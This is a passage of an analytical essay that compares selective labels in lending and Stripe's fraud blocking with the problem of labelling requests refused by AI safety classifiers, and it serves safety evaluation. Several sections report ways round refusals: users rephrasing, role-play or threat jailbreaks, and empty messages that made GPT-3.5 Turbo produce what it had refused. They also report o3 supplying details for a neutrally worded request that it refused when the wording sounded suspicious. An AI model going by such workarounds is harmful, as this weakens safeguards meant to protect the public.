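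*Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring* (Kiefer and Larson, 2004) considers where a bank should experiment. A bank can use its records to decide whether to keep lending to the riskiest applicants it now accepts, but it has no data on whether to start lending to the safest applicants it now rejects. Kiefer and Larson advise making some loans just past the threshold, then re-estimating and adjusting the rule in small steps. Accuracy matters little far beyond the threshold, because a bank that lends only to people with less than a 5% chance of default does not need to know whether someone's chance is 60% or 70%.

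Few lenders seem to follow this advice, mainly because of the cost. Lenders that follow it have little reason to publish the results, and Henley blames commercial confidentiality for some of the gaps in the literature. Monedo, which approved 1,967 loans at random, is one documented case. The British lender that suspended its rule in 1997 and accepted virtually everyone obtained similar information without random selection. A payments company has described the full procedure, including the problems it ran into.

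### Stripe's blocked payments

Stripe processes online payments for other businesses and blocks those that look fraudulent. Its classifier scores each payment from 0 to 100 and, in the simplest version, blocks everything above 50. As with loans, Stripe never learns whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. If it allows a fraudulent payment, it eventually finds out because the cardholder disputes the charge, though this can take two months.

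In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat explained how this undermined retraining. A model trained on nine months of payments looked good, but when the company trained a second model a year later with the same features and algorithm, the results were much worse. Fraudsters had adapted somewhat, but not enough to explain such a large drop. Meanwhile, the first model had been blocking the frauds it recognised, so their outcomes were missing from the second model's training data.

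Stripe's first remedy was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrated the calculation with made-up figures. Out of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50 and 100,000 score above 50. Stripe allows all 900,000, and 10,000 of them turn out to be fraudulent. It also allows 5,000 of the 100,000, and 4,000 of those 5,000 turn out to be fraudulent.

Precision is the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent. Here it is an estimated 4,000 / 5,000, or 80%, so a fifth of the payments Stripe blocks are legitimate. Recall is the share of all fraud that the classifier catches. Each of the 4,000 frauds has a weight of 20, so there are about 80,000 frauds among the payments due for blocking. Adding the 10,000 that scored below 50 gives 90,000 in total, so recall is 80,000 / 90,000, or 89%. Without the 5% sample, Stripe would know about the 10,000 frauds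 it missed but couldn't estimate how many it caught.

The standard error of the precision estimate is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 5,000), or about 0.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 79% to 81%. One standard error is equivalent to about 570 of the estimated 80,000 frauds, and an error of that size changes recall by less than a tenth of a percentage point. With a sample of only 50 payments, the standard error of precision would be ten times as large, nearly 6 points. The standard error depends much more on the number of cases in the sample than on the percentage let through, so a small company needs a higher acceptance probability than a large one to learn the same amount.

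In this example, Stripe lets through 4,000 frauds that it would otherwise have stopped. In return, it gets a data set on which it can test any number of new models and thresholds. An ordinary A/B test, which sends some payments through one model and the rest through another, compares only the models that are running.

### Letting the acceptance probability fall with the score

Allowing a uniform 5% of blocked payments incurs much of the fraud loss on payments whose outcomes reveal little. A payment that scores 51 may well be legitimate, so its outcome is informative, while one that scores 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, and allowing it mostly costs money. Manapat suggested setting a budget, for instance $10,000 of deliberate fraud losses a month, and spending most of it near the threshold. Stripe therefore replaced the fixed 5% with a probability that falls as the score rises, down to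 perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 for the highest scores.

Each payment then has its own weight. The table follows a small example from the talk.

| Score | Acceptance probability | Result of the draw | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | None needed | Legitimate | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | None needed | Fraudulent | 1 |
| 55 | 0.30 | Blocked | Unknown | None |
| Between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | Allowed | Legitimate | 4 |
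| 65 | 0.20 | Allowed | Fraudulent | 5 |

Under the current threshold of 50, the observed payments due for blocking have a total weight of 9. Fraud accounts for 5 of that, so precision is 56%. The observed fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 83%. If Stripe raised the threshold to 62, only the last row would be blocked, precision would be 100%, and recall would still be 83%. If it lowered the threshold to 40, precision would be 60% and recall 100%. Stripe can compare the three policies without running the two new ones. Four observed payments are far too few to support a decision. With a large table, Manapat recommends measuring the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which means drawing rows at random with replacement, recalculating precision and recall, repeating this perhaps a thousand times, and seeing how widely the answers vary.

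Low acceptance probabilities have a statistical cost. If each payment gets its own independent draw, the variance of the estimated number of frauds is the sum, over every fraudulent payment, of

(1 − pᵢ) / pᵢ.

A fraud with an acceptance probability of 5% adds 19 to this sum, while one with a probability of one in 10,000 adds 9,999, about 526 times as much. Usually no payment with such a low probability gets through, and the estimate is slightly too low. When one occasionally does, the estimate rises sharply.

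Stripe saw this happen when it tried to track precision and recall over a moving 90-day window. The figures jumped around, although the classifier had not changed. Manapat traced the jumps to single payments with very high weights that entered the window and left it three months later. If one honest payment with a weight of 10,000 enters the data in the earlier example, the estimated number of payments due for blocking rises from 100,000 to 110,000, and precision falls from 80% to 73%.

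Manapat advises choosing the shape of the curve with this in mind and checking that there is enough data to support it. A minimum acceptance probability would help. If it were 1%, no weight could exceed 100, but the company would have to let through more payments that it is almost sure are fraudulent. The company could instead set the probability to zero above some score, but its estimates would then not cover those payments. Either option is better than a probability so small that the estimate depends on whether one rare case happened to get through.

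Stripe made one draw for each checkout session and either allowed every attempt in it or blocked them all. A fraudster whose card is declined will often try again, perhaps ten times in a row. If each attempt had its own draw, ten attempts by one person would count as ten independent pieces of evidence, and the calculated uncertainty would be too small.

Separate draws would also be easy to exploit. With a 5% chance per attempt, someone who tries ten times has a 40% chance of being accepted at least once. People can make repeated attempts with an AI model by rephrasing a refused question, so a developer would need to make one draw per user or conversation and keep to it.

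### The South African experiment

The best-documented example of random acceptance in lending is *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007), which tested whether expensive loans help or harm borrowers. The experiment took place at a South African company that made small loans to the working poor, typically for four months at an annual rate of 200%. The company rejected about half of its new applicants. Its senior managers agreed to the experiment because they suspected that branch staff were too strict.

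The experiment ran in eight branches for two months in late 2004. Loan officers approved about 1,700 new applications in the usual way and rejected 1,492. They then had to class each rejected application as egregious or marginal. The 705 egregious applications involved suspected fraud, very heavy debts, a terrible credit history, legal problems or no way to contact the applicant. These had no chance of acceptance, and an AI developer would need the same precaution for its most dangerous topics. From the 787 marginal applicants, a computer program randomly selected some for the officers to approve, with a probability of 0.50 for those with relatively good credit scores and 0.25 for those with worse scores. The applicants did not know about the random selection.

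The program selected 325 applicants for approval, but only 172 of them (53%) got a loan. Branch managers had the final say, and their pay depended partly on how well their loans performed. The company had trained them to follow the program and monitored whether they did, but considered it impractical to change their pay for the experiment. Staff almost always complied when the program left an applicant rejected, and only seven of those 462 applicants got a loan.

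The 172 loans did better than the original rejections would suggest.

| | Marginal loans | Loans approved normally |
|---|---|---|
| Number of loans | 172 | 1,405 |
| Repaid in full by May 2005 | 71.5% | 76.4% |
| Profit per loan, before staff costs | R266 | R344 |
| Profit per loan, after estimated staff costs | R201 | R284 |

The company's managers considered R201, about $32, easily enough to justify the loans. With only 172 marginal loans, the R83 difference in profit could be due to chance (p = 0.20). Karlan and Zinman also warn that their profit figures depend on debatable assumptions about staff time. Still, the officers had rejected a group of people to whom the company could lend at a profit. The company had no chance to act on the finding as an independent firm, because a bank holding company absorbed it in 2005.

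Credit scores did not separate good and bad risks within the marginal group. Of the marginal borrowers with lower scores, 75% repaid in full, compared with 68% of those with higher scores. Among normally approved borrowers, those with higher scores did better, as expected, with 78% repaying in full compared with 69% of those with lower scores. The reversal in the marginal group could easily be chance, since each marginal subgroup had fewer than 90 loans. A control group quickly becomes too small when a lender divides it up.

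### What non-compliance does to the labels

The 71.5% figure covers only the applicants whom the program selected and staff then approved, not all marginal applicants. Staff turned down 153 of the 325 people selected, presumably those who worried them most, which brought back the selective labels that the random draw was supposed to remove. Nobody knows how those 153 would have repaid. If none of them had repaid in full, the rate for all 325 would be 38%, and if all of them had, it would be 85%.

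Weighting cannot correct this. For an applicant in the group with a probability of 0.50, the chance of getting a loan was 50% multiplied by the probability that the branch manager would agree. Nobody recorded that second probability, and it probably depended on things missing from the file. A weight of 2 would therefore be too low for everyone in that group, by an unknown amount that differs between applicants.

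Non-compliance affected Karlan and Zinman's main question much less. They surveyed both the people selected for approval and the people left rejected, whether or not they had received a loan, and compared the two groups as the program had assigned them. This is called an intention-to-treat comparison, and it works for outcomes that exist for everyone. Six to twelve months later, people selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job and 6 points less likely to live in a household that had gone hungry in the past month. They also reported somewhat more stress, though the difference was not clearly significant. Repayment can't be compared this way, since a person without a loan has nothing to repay.

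The 71.5% is still useful for predicting what would happen if the company encouraged its staff to approve more marginal applicants but left them the final decision. It would be a poor guide to an automatic rule that lent to all those applicants. An AI developer could face the same difficulty if a request gets past the classifier because of the draw and the model then declines to answer it. The developer would have no answer to examine, and the requests that the model declines are likely to be the more worrying ones. It would have to record these cases separately rather than drop them from the sample.

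A later study in the Philippines, *Expanding Micro-Enterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009), used the same design on a larger scale. Of 1,601 marginal applicants to a lender in Manila, credit-scoring software randomly selected 1,272 for approval. Compliance seems to have been imperfect there too, since the survey team interviewed 459 applicants who had not been approved, more than the 329 the draw had left unselected.

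### How long to keep accepting at random

A control group costs money as long as it runs, so the lender must decide when to stop. Suppose it rejects a group of applicants who look identical on file. It thinks either 90% or 60% of them would repay, and considers the two equally likely. Each repaid loan gains the lender 0.2 and each default loses it 0.8, so it breaks even if 80% repay. It expects 75% to repay on average, for a loss of 0.05 per loan, so a lender that considers only the next loan will reject the group forever.

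Now suppose the lender makes 50 loans to find out. Its expected loss is 2.5, and it will almost certainly learn from the 50 outcomes which rate is true. If the rate is 60%, the lender rejects the group again. If it is 90%, each later loan earns 0.1 on average. The chance of that is one half, so the trial is worth 0.05 per future applicant and recovers its expected loss once another 50 people from the group have applied.

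Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, turned this reasoning into an exact rule. Let c be the repayment rate at which the lender breaks even, p̂ its current estimate of the group's repayment rate after n outcomes, and γ a discount factor below 1, which makes later profits count for less than earlier ones. The value of the lender's best policy is

V(n, p̂) = max{ p̂ − c + γ[ p̂ · V(after a repayment) + (1 − p̂) · V(after a default) ], 0 }.

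The term p̂ − c is the expected profit on the next loan. The square brackets contain the value of the lender's position after it sees whether that loan is repaid. A repayment raises the estimate from p̂ to (np̂ + 1)/(n + 1), and a default lowers it to np̂/(n + 1). The zero is the value of stopping. The lender should continue as long as the first expression is above zero, even if p̂ − c is negative, because the information from the loan can be worth more than the expected loss.

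Wei proved that the lowest acceptable estimate rises as the number of outcomes grows. The lender is lenient at first, because one more result can change its decision, and it becomes stricter until it lends only if the estimated rate is above c. Once it stops lending, it gets no more data, so it never resumes. A group that would have repaid well can be shut out permanently after a run of bad luck, and the rule allows this because the expected cost of further tests is too high. Wei also points out that the rule is unfair, because it gives early applicants the benefit of the doubt but not later ones with identical files.

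The answer changes if the lender gives future profits the same weight as present ones and maximises its average profit over an unlimited number of applicants. Wei showed that the lender should then never reduce the acceptance probability to zero, because any finite cost of learning becomes negligible over an endless future. The theorem does not determine how high the probability should be, since accepting everyone and accepting one applicant in a thousand both satisfy it. Wei mentions but does not analyse a sensible approach in which the lender explores first and then applies what it has learned, with the exploratory phase growing more slowly than the total number of applicants.

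Neither result quite fits a real lender. Wei's applicants are all alike and their repayment rate never changes, so the next 50 applicants are as good a sample as any other 50. Real applicants in December may differ from those in June, so a draw spread over the year is safer than a single burst of lending. Repayment rates also change over time. Henley lists the economy, demographic shifts and changing attitudes among the causes, and thinks the economy is probably the most important. An estimate that was accurate before a recession may be wrong after it, which is a reason to keep a small control group running even after the original question has been answered.

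Wei also summarises work by Niki Kilbertus and colleagues on the more realistic case where applicants differ. They showed that a lender that learns only from data produced by a fixed threshold may never find the best policy, but that it can if the existing policy gives every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. Their analysis leaves out the cost of the loans made while learning, which Wei's model adds.

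### What the lost loans buy

Control groups are expensive for the number of cases they provide, because many of the loans go bad, as about two thirds of Monedo's did. The return depends on how the lender uses the information, and the evidence suggests that retraining the scorecard is often the less valuable use.

Henley compared scorecards trained on all applicants, including those the old rule would have rejected, with scorecards trained only on those it would have accepted. When the old rule accepted the best 70% and the new scorecards also accepted 70%, the bad rate among accepted applicants was 19.7% with full training data and 20.2% without the rejected applicants. Training on only the best 50% raised the bad rate to 21.1%. The old rule in these tests was a good one. Weaker old rules, which used fewer features, accepted a more representative sample of applicants, so full data made no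 significant difference.

A rough calculation shows what the half-point improvement is worth. If 31.3% of all Henley's test applicants were bad and 19.7% of the accepted 70% were, then nearly 60% of the rejected applicants must have been bad, so a control group of 1,000 would contain almost 600 bad accounts. If that group delivered the whole improvement of 0.54 points, the lender would have to accept about 110,000 further customers before the defaults avoided matched those incurred. The true figure could be higher, because Henley's better scorecard was built using the outcomes of all the rejected applicants, or lower, because the calculation ignores the profit on the 400 or so good accounts in the control group. A large lender could recover the cost within a year, but a small one might never do so.

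*Sample selection bias in credit scoring models* reports that the safer the applicants a model is trained on, the less accurately it predicts for the whole pool and the more the lender overestimates its accuracy. A strict lender therefore gains most from a control group, and much of the gain is a less biased test of the model. Testing takes far fewer cases than retraining, as the example of the invented lender's 40 loans showed.

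The cost also depends on which grades receive the extra loans. Kiefer and Larson simulated a bank with 20 grades of applicant that lends to the 11 safest. The bank fits a standard model to 11,000 loans, but the model misses a slight curve in the true relationship between grade and default. For grade 12, just past the threshold, it predicts a default rate of 5.2%, while the true rate is 4.1%. On $100 million of loans to that grade, the bank would expect to lose $5.2 million but would actually lose about $4.1 million, so it might turn away profitable customers.

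Kiefer and Larson then kept the number of loans constant and moved some of them to grade 12. If the bank took these evenly from all the other grades, its average default rate rose from 0.82% to 1.09%, or about 30 extra defaults in 11,000 loans. If it took them all from grade 11, the rate rose only to 0.91%, or about 10 extra defaults. Taking them from grade 11 was also at least as informative. The model's prediction for grade 12 improved to about 4.5%, and the chance that a standard test would detect the missing curve rose from 24% to 40%. The bank could also ignore the model and count the defaults in grade 12. With about 1,000 loans there, the measured default rate would have a standard error of roughly 0.6 percentage points, so one experiment of this size would often, but not always, show that the model had overestimated defaults.

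## Choosing what a refused request is to be labelled with

A lender that accepts applicants at random counts defaults, but an AI developer that let refused requests through at random would first have to decide what to count. "Harmful" could mean that the request breaks the rules, that the answer would help a criminal, that the person means harm, or that someone is later injured. Often only some of these are true of a given request, and some are much easier for a developer to observe than others.

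### Default as an outcome

A loan contract states how much the borrower owes and when, so anyone with access to the account can see a missed payment. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) publishes a rule for when a borrower is in default, which applies to banks that use their own estimates of risk. A borrower is in default once a material debt is more than 90 days overdue, or once the bank thinks full repayment is unlikely without a step such as selling the collateral. National supervisors may extend the 90 days to up to 180 for consumer loans. The bank must record defaults under this definition and have a written policy on when it may restart the count of overdue days.

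Deciding that a borrower is "unlikely to pay" takes judgment, although the rules list signs to look for, such as a bankruptcy filing. Lenders also define default differently. Monedo counted borrowers who were three months in arrears, while the British lender in Crook and Banasik's data counted accounts that went to debt recovery within a year. Still, two clerks with the same account records and the same definition would nearly always agree on whether a borrower had defaulted, and neither would need to know why the borrower stopped paying.

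Few decisions have an outcome as convenient as whether a loan was repaid. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) describe a "construct gap" between what a decision is about and what the records contain. Their main example is a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The workers want to know whether a child is at risk, but the models that assist them predict whether the authorities will remove the child from the home, because removals are what the records contain. A child can be at serious risk and get help without being removed. The gap is small for a lender, since an unpaid loan is close to what it wants to avoid, but an AI developer's records contain no comparable entry for harm.

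### Four labels for one request

Suppose someone asks Fable 5 how to grow a particular virus for a live vaccine, and a classifier refuses. The policy label is a judgment of whether the request breaks the written policy, and the output label is a judgment of whether the model's answer would be harmful. The intent label records whether the person meant to do harm, and the consequence label records whether the answer led to harm. If the person is a vaccine researcher, the request may well break the policy and the answer may be dangerous if misused, but the intent is good and nobody is harmed.

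| Label | Who can supply it | How soon | Must the user get the answer first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy label | Anyone qualified to apply the written policy | As soon as they read the request | No |
| Output label | Someone who can judge the model's draft answer | As soon as they read the draft | No, because the developer can withhold the draft |
| Intent label | Only the person asking, who may lie | Often never | No, and an answer seldom settles it |
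| Consequence label | Victims, police or investigators | Months or years later, often never | Yes |
| Default on a loan | The lender, from its own accounts | Typically within a year or so | Yes, the borrower must get the loan |

Labelling refused requests is therefore easier than labelling refused loans in one way and harder in another. A developer can get a policy label or an output label without serving the request, because it has the full text and can have the model draft an answer that nobody outside the company sees. But even if the developer serves the request, it will seldom find out what the person intended or did, whereas a lender that makes a loan is almost sure to learn the outcome.

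Whether a refusal is a false positive depends only on the policy label. Anthropic showed how much a developer can do with written rules alone. It trains its biology classifier from a "constitution", a set of rules that separate allowed content from content to block. For the August 2026 retraining, the company rewrote those rules to describe benign uses in detail and asked internal and external experts for comments. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. None of these steps requires serving a refused request.

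A policy label reflects any flaws in the policy and can change when the policy does, so the developer has to record which version the reviewer used. Agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee that a label is right either. De-Arteaga and colleagues propose learning from experts where they agree and from recorded outcomes elsewhere, but warn that experts can agree because they share a mistaken belief or a bias. Later events can reveal some of those mistakes on the hotline, but reviewers of AI requests would be corrected this way much less often.

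The output label concerns the danger of the information itself. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes two requests for exactly the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. OpenAI's model o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. OpenAI responded by training later models to focus on the safety of the answer, and the test in its policy is now whether a response would "materially lower the barrier to harmful action".

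An output label depends on both the request and the model. GPT-5, trained in the new way, withheld the details that o3 had supplied and pointed the user to safety standards, so the same prompt would get a different output label for each model. The label can also vary between attempts, so Yuan and colleagues graded four separate answers to each of about 9,000 prompts. Graders also need to check for more than step-by-step instructions. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that general answers to ambiguous requests were often unsafe if they kept to the risky topic, because they could still reveal mechanisms or weak points. Answers that first turned the request into a safer task were unsafe much less often.

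### Why the text does not settle intent

Uppaal and colleagues built their benchmark to separate a task from the reason for doing it. Each of its 115 sets of prompts contains a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, with the same subject, kind of help and level of detail, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. Four human annotators could accept nearly all the intended labels because the researchers had worded each prompt to convey a motive or leave it out. For every ambiguous prompt, the researchers also recorded a plausible good use and a plausible misuse. Both fit the same wording, so the prompt alone would not show which one a real user had in mind.

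Yuan and colleagues also sorted prompts into benign, dual-use and malicious, using only the text. They call intent "relatively subjective" and report that their classifier labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious. Such a classifier measures apparent intent, and a careful criminal can control how a request appears. Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

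Developers can reason about intent without labelling it. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, acknowledges that Claude typically can't verify who it is talking to and that people sometimes invent credentials to get past safeguards. It tells Claude to weigh, among other factors, the probability of harm given the plausible reasons behind a request. That probability describes everyone who might send the message, so it can justify a refusal but doesn't show whether a particular sender was dangerous. Anthropic also has a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards. Checking someone's profession changes the probability of harm, but a genuine scientist can still intend it.

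### How harm comes to light

A case in Canada shows how late a consequence can appear. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected a ChatGPT account that broke the company's usage policy, and OpenAI banned the account after human review. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had not referred the case to the police because it had seen no "credible and imminent planning". About eight months after the detection, the account's 18-year-old owner allegedly killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026).

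OpenAI had its policy label for the account in June 2025. Its judgment of how dangerous the person was depended on the criteria it used, and O'Leary wrote that under the revised criteria the company would refer the same account to the police. OpenAI learned of the attack from outside the company, months after it had closed the account. Most misuse would be harder to notice than a mass shooting. If someone uses an answer to write a better scam email, for example, the developer's logs won't show the victim.

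Even an attack by a known user can serve as a consequence label only if someone shows that an answer contributed to it and that the attacker could not easily have found the same help elsewhere. Anthropic tells Claude to consider this counterfactual impact, for example whether the information is freely available. A lender, by contrast, can label a loan as defaulted without showing what caused the default.

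Watching for harm can also prevent it. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that a social worker's visit after a call to the child-abuse hotline may reduce the risk it was supposed to assess. Similarly, a developer that bans a user who looks dangerous may prevent the misuse it was waiting to record. Banning the user is the right thing to do, but it leaves the request without a label.

### What follow-up on 1,000 served requests would show

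Suppose a developer answers 1,000 requests it would normally refuse, and people misuse 1% of the answers. Following up as best it can, the developer catches 5% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.5% of the benign use.

| | Number | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|
| Misused answers | 10 | 0.5 |
| Benign uses | 990 | 4.95 |
| Total | 1,000 | 5.45 |

The developer expects about 5.5 flags, of which 0.5 are true. It would expect 5 if there were no misuse, so it can learn about misuse from the trial only if it can distinguish 5.5 flags from 5.

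Epidemiologists have a standard correction for imperfect tests, which Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, explain. Let f be the share of cases flagged, c the share of real misuse that follow-up catches, and w the share of benign use it wrongly flags. The estimated rate of misuse is

(f − w) / (c − w).

Here that is (0.00545 − 0.005) / (0.05 − 0.005) = 0.01, or 1%, which is correct. The standard error, if the developer knows c and w exactly, is

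√( f(1 − f) / n ) / (c − w).

With n = 1,000 this comes to about 5.2 percentage points, five times the rate the developer is trying to measure. It is this large because of the division by c − w. Edwards and colleagues warn that the variance becomes large when a test flags real cases only slightly more often than it flags the rest.

Five flags give an estimate of 0%, and each additional flag raises it by 2.2 points, so ten give 11%. With four or fewer, which would happen more than a third of the time, the estimate is negative. If follow-up were perfect, the standard error would be 0.3 points. Judged by standard error, the 1,000 served requests provide about as much information on misuse as four requests whose consequences the developer knew for certain.

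To reduce the standard error to half a point, the developer would have to run a larger trial, answering about 107,000 requests, and people would misuse about 1,070 of the answers. That harm would limit which requests the developer could include.

The calculation is also optimistic, because it assumes that the developer knows the error rates. If follow-up flags 0.6% of benign use but the developer believes the figure is 0.5%, the corrected estimate will centre on 3.2% instead of 1%, however many requests the developer serves. Estimating the rate of wrong flags with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would take about 5,000 uses known to be benign. To measure the share of misuse that follow-up catches, the developer would need a representative group of confirmed misusers, including those who normally escape notice.

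Edwards and colleagues consider the lack of such information perhaps the largest barrier to using the correction. In their example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV, or 5.3%. The test caught about 94% of infections, a far higher detection rate than any follow-up of AI users could achieve. The corrected figure was 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the false-positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

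### What people do after a refusal

Users' later behaviour is one of the few things a developer can observe directly. *RAW* ("Refusal Aversion in the Wild"; Kireyev, 2026) measured whether people keep talking to a model after it refuses them. The method relies on AI models choosing their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. In one set of logs, ten conversations opened with an identical request for a cartoon episode involving hypnosis. GPT-4 Turbo refused nine times and complied once.

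This accident resembles a lender's random draw, except that nobody set or recorded the probabilities, so Kireyev estimated them from each prompt's content and a score for how risky it looked. The data were 354,127 English-language conversations with 15 models, drawn from two public collections, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some models appeared in more than one sample, giving 19 model-sample combinations. The analysis used conversations whose first message showed at least a slight sign of risk. The outcome was whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply.

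Write T = 1 if the model refused, Y(1) for whether the user would write again after a refusal, and Y(0) for whether the same user would write again after an answer. Kireyev estimated

E[ Y(1) − Y(0) | T = 1 ],

the average effect of a refusal on the conversations that actually got one. The estimate combines a model that predicts who will write again with inverse-probability weights that correct its errors. It is valid only if the prompt's content and risk score capture everything that affects both the refusal and the user's next move.

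Thirteen of the 19 combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of these, a refusal reduced the chance of another message by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The size of the effect depended on the users as well as the model, since refusals by the same version of GPT-4o reduced the chance by 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample chosen for risky prompts. Simple comparisons were misleading. For the model Koala-13b, refused users were 21 points less likely to write again, but the adjusted difference was only 3 points, because people who send risky prompts often leave whatever the reply.

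Kireyev then had an AI model classify 3,046 messages that people sent after a refusal. Of those that contained text, 58% repeated or rephrased the refused request, and another 20% tried to get around the refusal with jailbreak tactics such as role-play or threats. In a sample of messages sent after a model had complied, 6.5% used such tactics. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo data, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. Sending an empty message made the model try again, and in a spot check it often produced what it had just refused.

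These findings show whether users persisted, which is a poor guide to their intent. A student whose harmless question was refused has reason to rephrase it, but so does a criminal. Leaving the conversation is just as ambiguous. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) reports interviews with people whom chatbots had refused during conversations about mental health. Some came to accept the refusal, while one switched from ChatGPT to Gemini. Kireyev, too, describes the outcome as continued interaction rather than satisfaction, and does not use it to infer what users wanted.

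An experiment in which researchers assigned the motives also gives no support to inferring intent from annoyance at a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 participants neutral questions with either a benign or a malicious reason for asking. For instance, a request for classic jokes might be for a coffee-table book or for material to offend people. The motive had a negligible effect on how participants rated the replies. Whether the reply matched their expectations mattered much more. Participants were only playing a part, so real criminals might react differently.

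Kireyev's method would also be hard to apply to a safety classifier. Kireyev had to exclude Llama-2-13b-chat because it refused 68% of risky prompts so predictably that few comparable prompts got an answer. A classifier with a fixed threshold is even more predictable, so the developer would have to add randomness.

### Later messages, account history and abuse reports

A developer could reply that it doesn't need complete labels, because later messages, account history and abuse reports each reveal some misuse and might together reveal enough. This reply has some merit. A user who writes "I want to blow up this building", an example from Yuan and colleagues, has stated their intent about as clearly as a developer can expect. Serving a request can also lead to a more revealing one. For example, someone who has learned how a pathogen spreads might then ask how to make it spread faster, and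 the developer would not have seen that second question if it had refused the first.

Most later messages show intent much less clearly. Suppose 1% of the people who write again after a refusal mean harm, and 60% of them try a jailbreak, compared with 20% of everyone else. Among 1,000 such people, 6 who mean harm and 198 who don't would try one. Only about 3% of those attempting a jailbreak would mean harm, even though people who mean harm are three times as likely to attempt one. Refusals may also provoke jailbreak attempts. If a developer counted these attempts as signs of bad intent, a stricter classifier could produce more of them and so appear justified.

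One advantage of account history is that it exists before the developer decides whether to serve a request. But it covers only one account, and people can open another. OpenAI has a system for detecting banned users who return, yet O'Leary reports that the company discovered the Tumbler Ridge suspect's second account only after the suspect's name became public.

Abuse reports depend on a victim who notices the harm and tells someone. In surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2005, 2011 and 2017, fraud victims, who knew they had been cheated, complained to someone beyond their family and friends in about 45% of cases (Anderson, 2021, *To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?*). A victim of a scam written with AI would also have to know which model wrote the scam before a complaint could reach the right developer, and the developer would have to match the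 complaint to one conversation among millions.

Combining the three sources could still improve the figures considerably. If this raised the share of misuse caught from 5% to 30% without adding wrong flags, the standard error in the example of 1,000 requests would fall from 5.2 points to just under 1. That is still about as large as the rate of misuse itself, but with 10,000 requests it would fall to 0.3 points. However, more sources usually bring more wrong flags, and the developer would still need to know both error rates.

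Partial labels are easier to use when the developer only wants to know which of two groups of requests is more dangerous. If follow-up has the same error rates in both groups, the group with more misuse will have a higher flag rate on average, though the gap in flag rates will be smaller than the gap in misuse. With the original flag rates of 5% for misuse and 0.5% for harmless requests, groups with misuse rates of 1% and 5% would have overall flag rates of 0.545% and 0.725%. The developer would have to serve about 15,600 requests in each group for that gap to reach two standard errors. Equal error rates are also a strong assumption, because people who plan serious harm may take more care to hide it than people who send spam. The more dangerous group could then produce fewer flags.

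## Labelling refused requests without serving them

A developer can check whether its refusals follow the written policy, and whether the withheld answers would have been harmful, even if it doesn't try to learn about intent and consequences. The methods range from paying experts to read requests, which costs the most per case, to running ready-made test prompts, which costs almost nothing.

### Expert review of a random sample

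The developer draws refused requests at random from its logs, and experts decide whether the written policy allows each one. The proportion they allow estimates the share of refusals that are false positives. As with a lender's control group, chance picks the cases, but here it only determines what the experts read. If the true share is r, the number of requests needed for a margin of error m at 95% confidence is

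n = 1.96² · r(1 − r) / m².

| Margin of error | Requests needed if r is 50% | Requests needed if r is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| ±10 points | 97 | 35 |
| ±5 points | 385 | 139 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 865 |
| ±1 point | 9,604 | 3,458 |

The 50% column is the safe choice when nobody knows r in advance. The numbers hardly depend on how many requests the classifier refused, but they apply only to independent cases, so repeated attempts by one user should count as little more than one case.

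Experts have to read far more requests when harm is rare. If they read n requests and find none harmful, the 95% upper limit on the harmful share is about 3/n. They can therefore show that fewer than one in 100 requests from the safety margin is harmful by reading 300, but they would need to read 300,000 to show that fewer than one in 100,000 is.

Disagreement between experts can add more uncertainty than sampling error does. Suppose two experts independently read the same 400 refused requests. They agree that the policy allows 300 and forbids 60, and they disagree about 40. The false-positive share is 75% if every disputed request breaks the policy and 85% if none does, while the sampling error is only about 4 points either way. Reading more requests would reduce the sampling error but not the 10-point gap. A third expert can settle the disputed cases, but the developer should report the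 range as well. If many of the disputes concern one rule, that rule is probably unclear and needs rewriting.

The treatment of disputed cases can greatly change a result. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took prompts that a model had refused although nobody had classed them as harmful, and measured what share the model would sometimes answer when asked again. Two AI judges labelled the replies. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol, the share ranged from 1.1% to 29.1% depending on how the calculation treated replies the judges disagreed on, because they disagreed mostly on borderline replies.

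A model can also do the reading, at a much lower cost. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested models that apply a written policy supplied with the text. The larger of its two published models matched the reference labels in 46.3% of cases, and an internal one in 52.2%. The test was strict, because a model had to be right under several policies at once. If there were five policies and a model was right 87% of the time on each, independently, it would score about 50%. Even so, experts would have to check a random sample of the model's labels before a developer relied on the rest.

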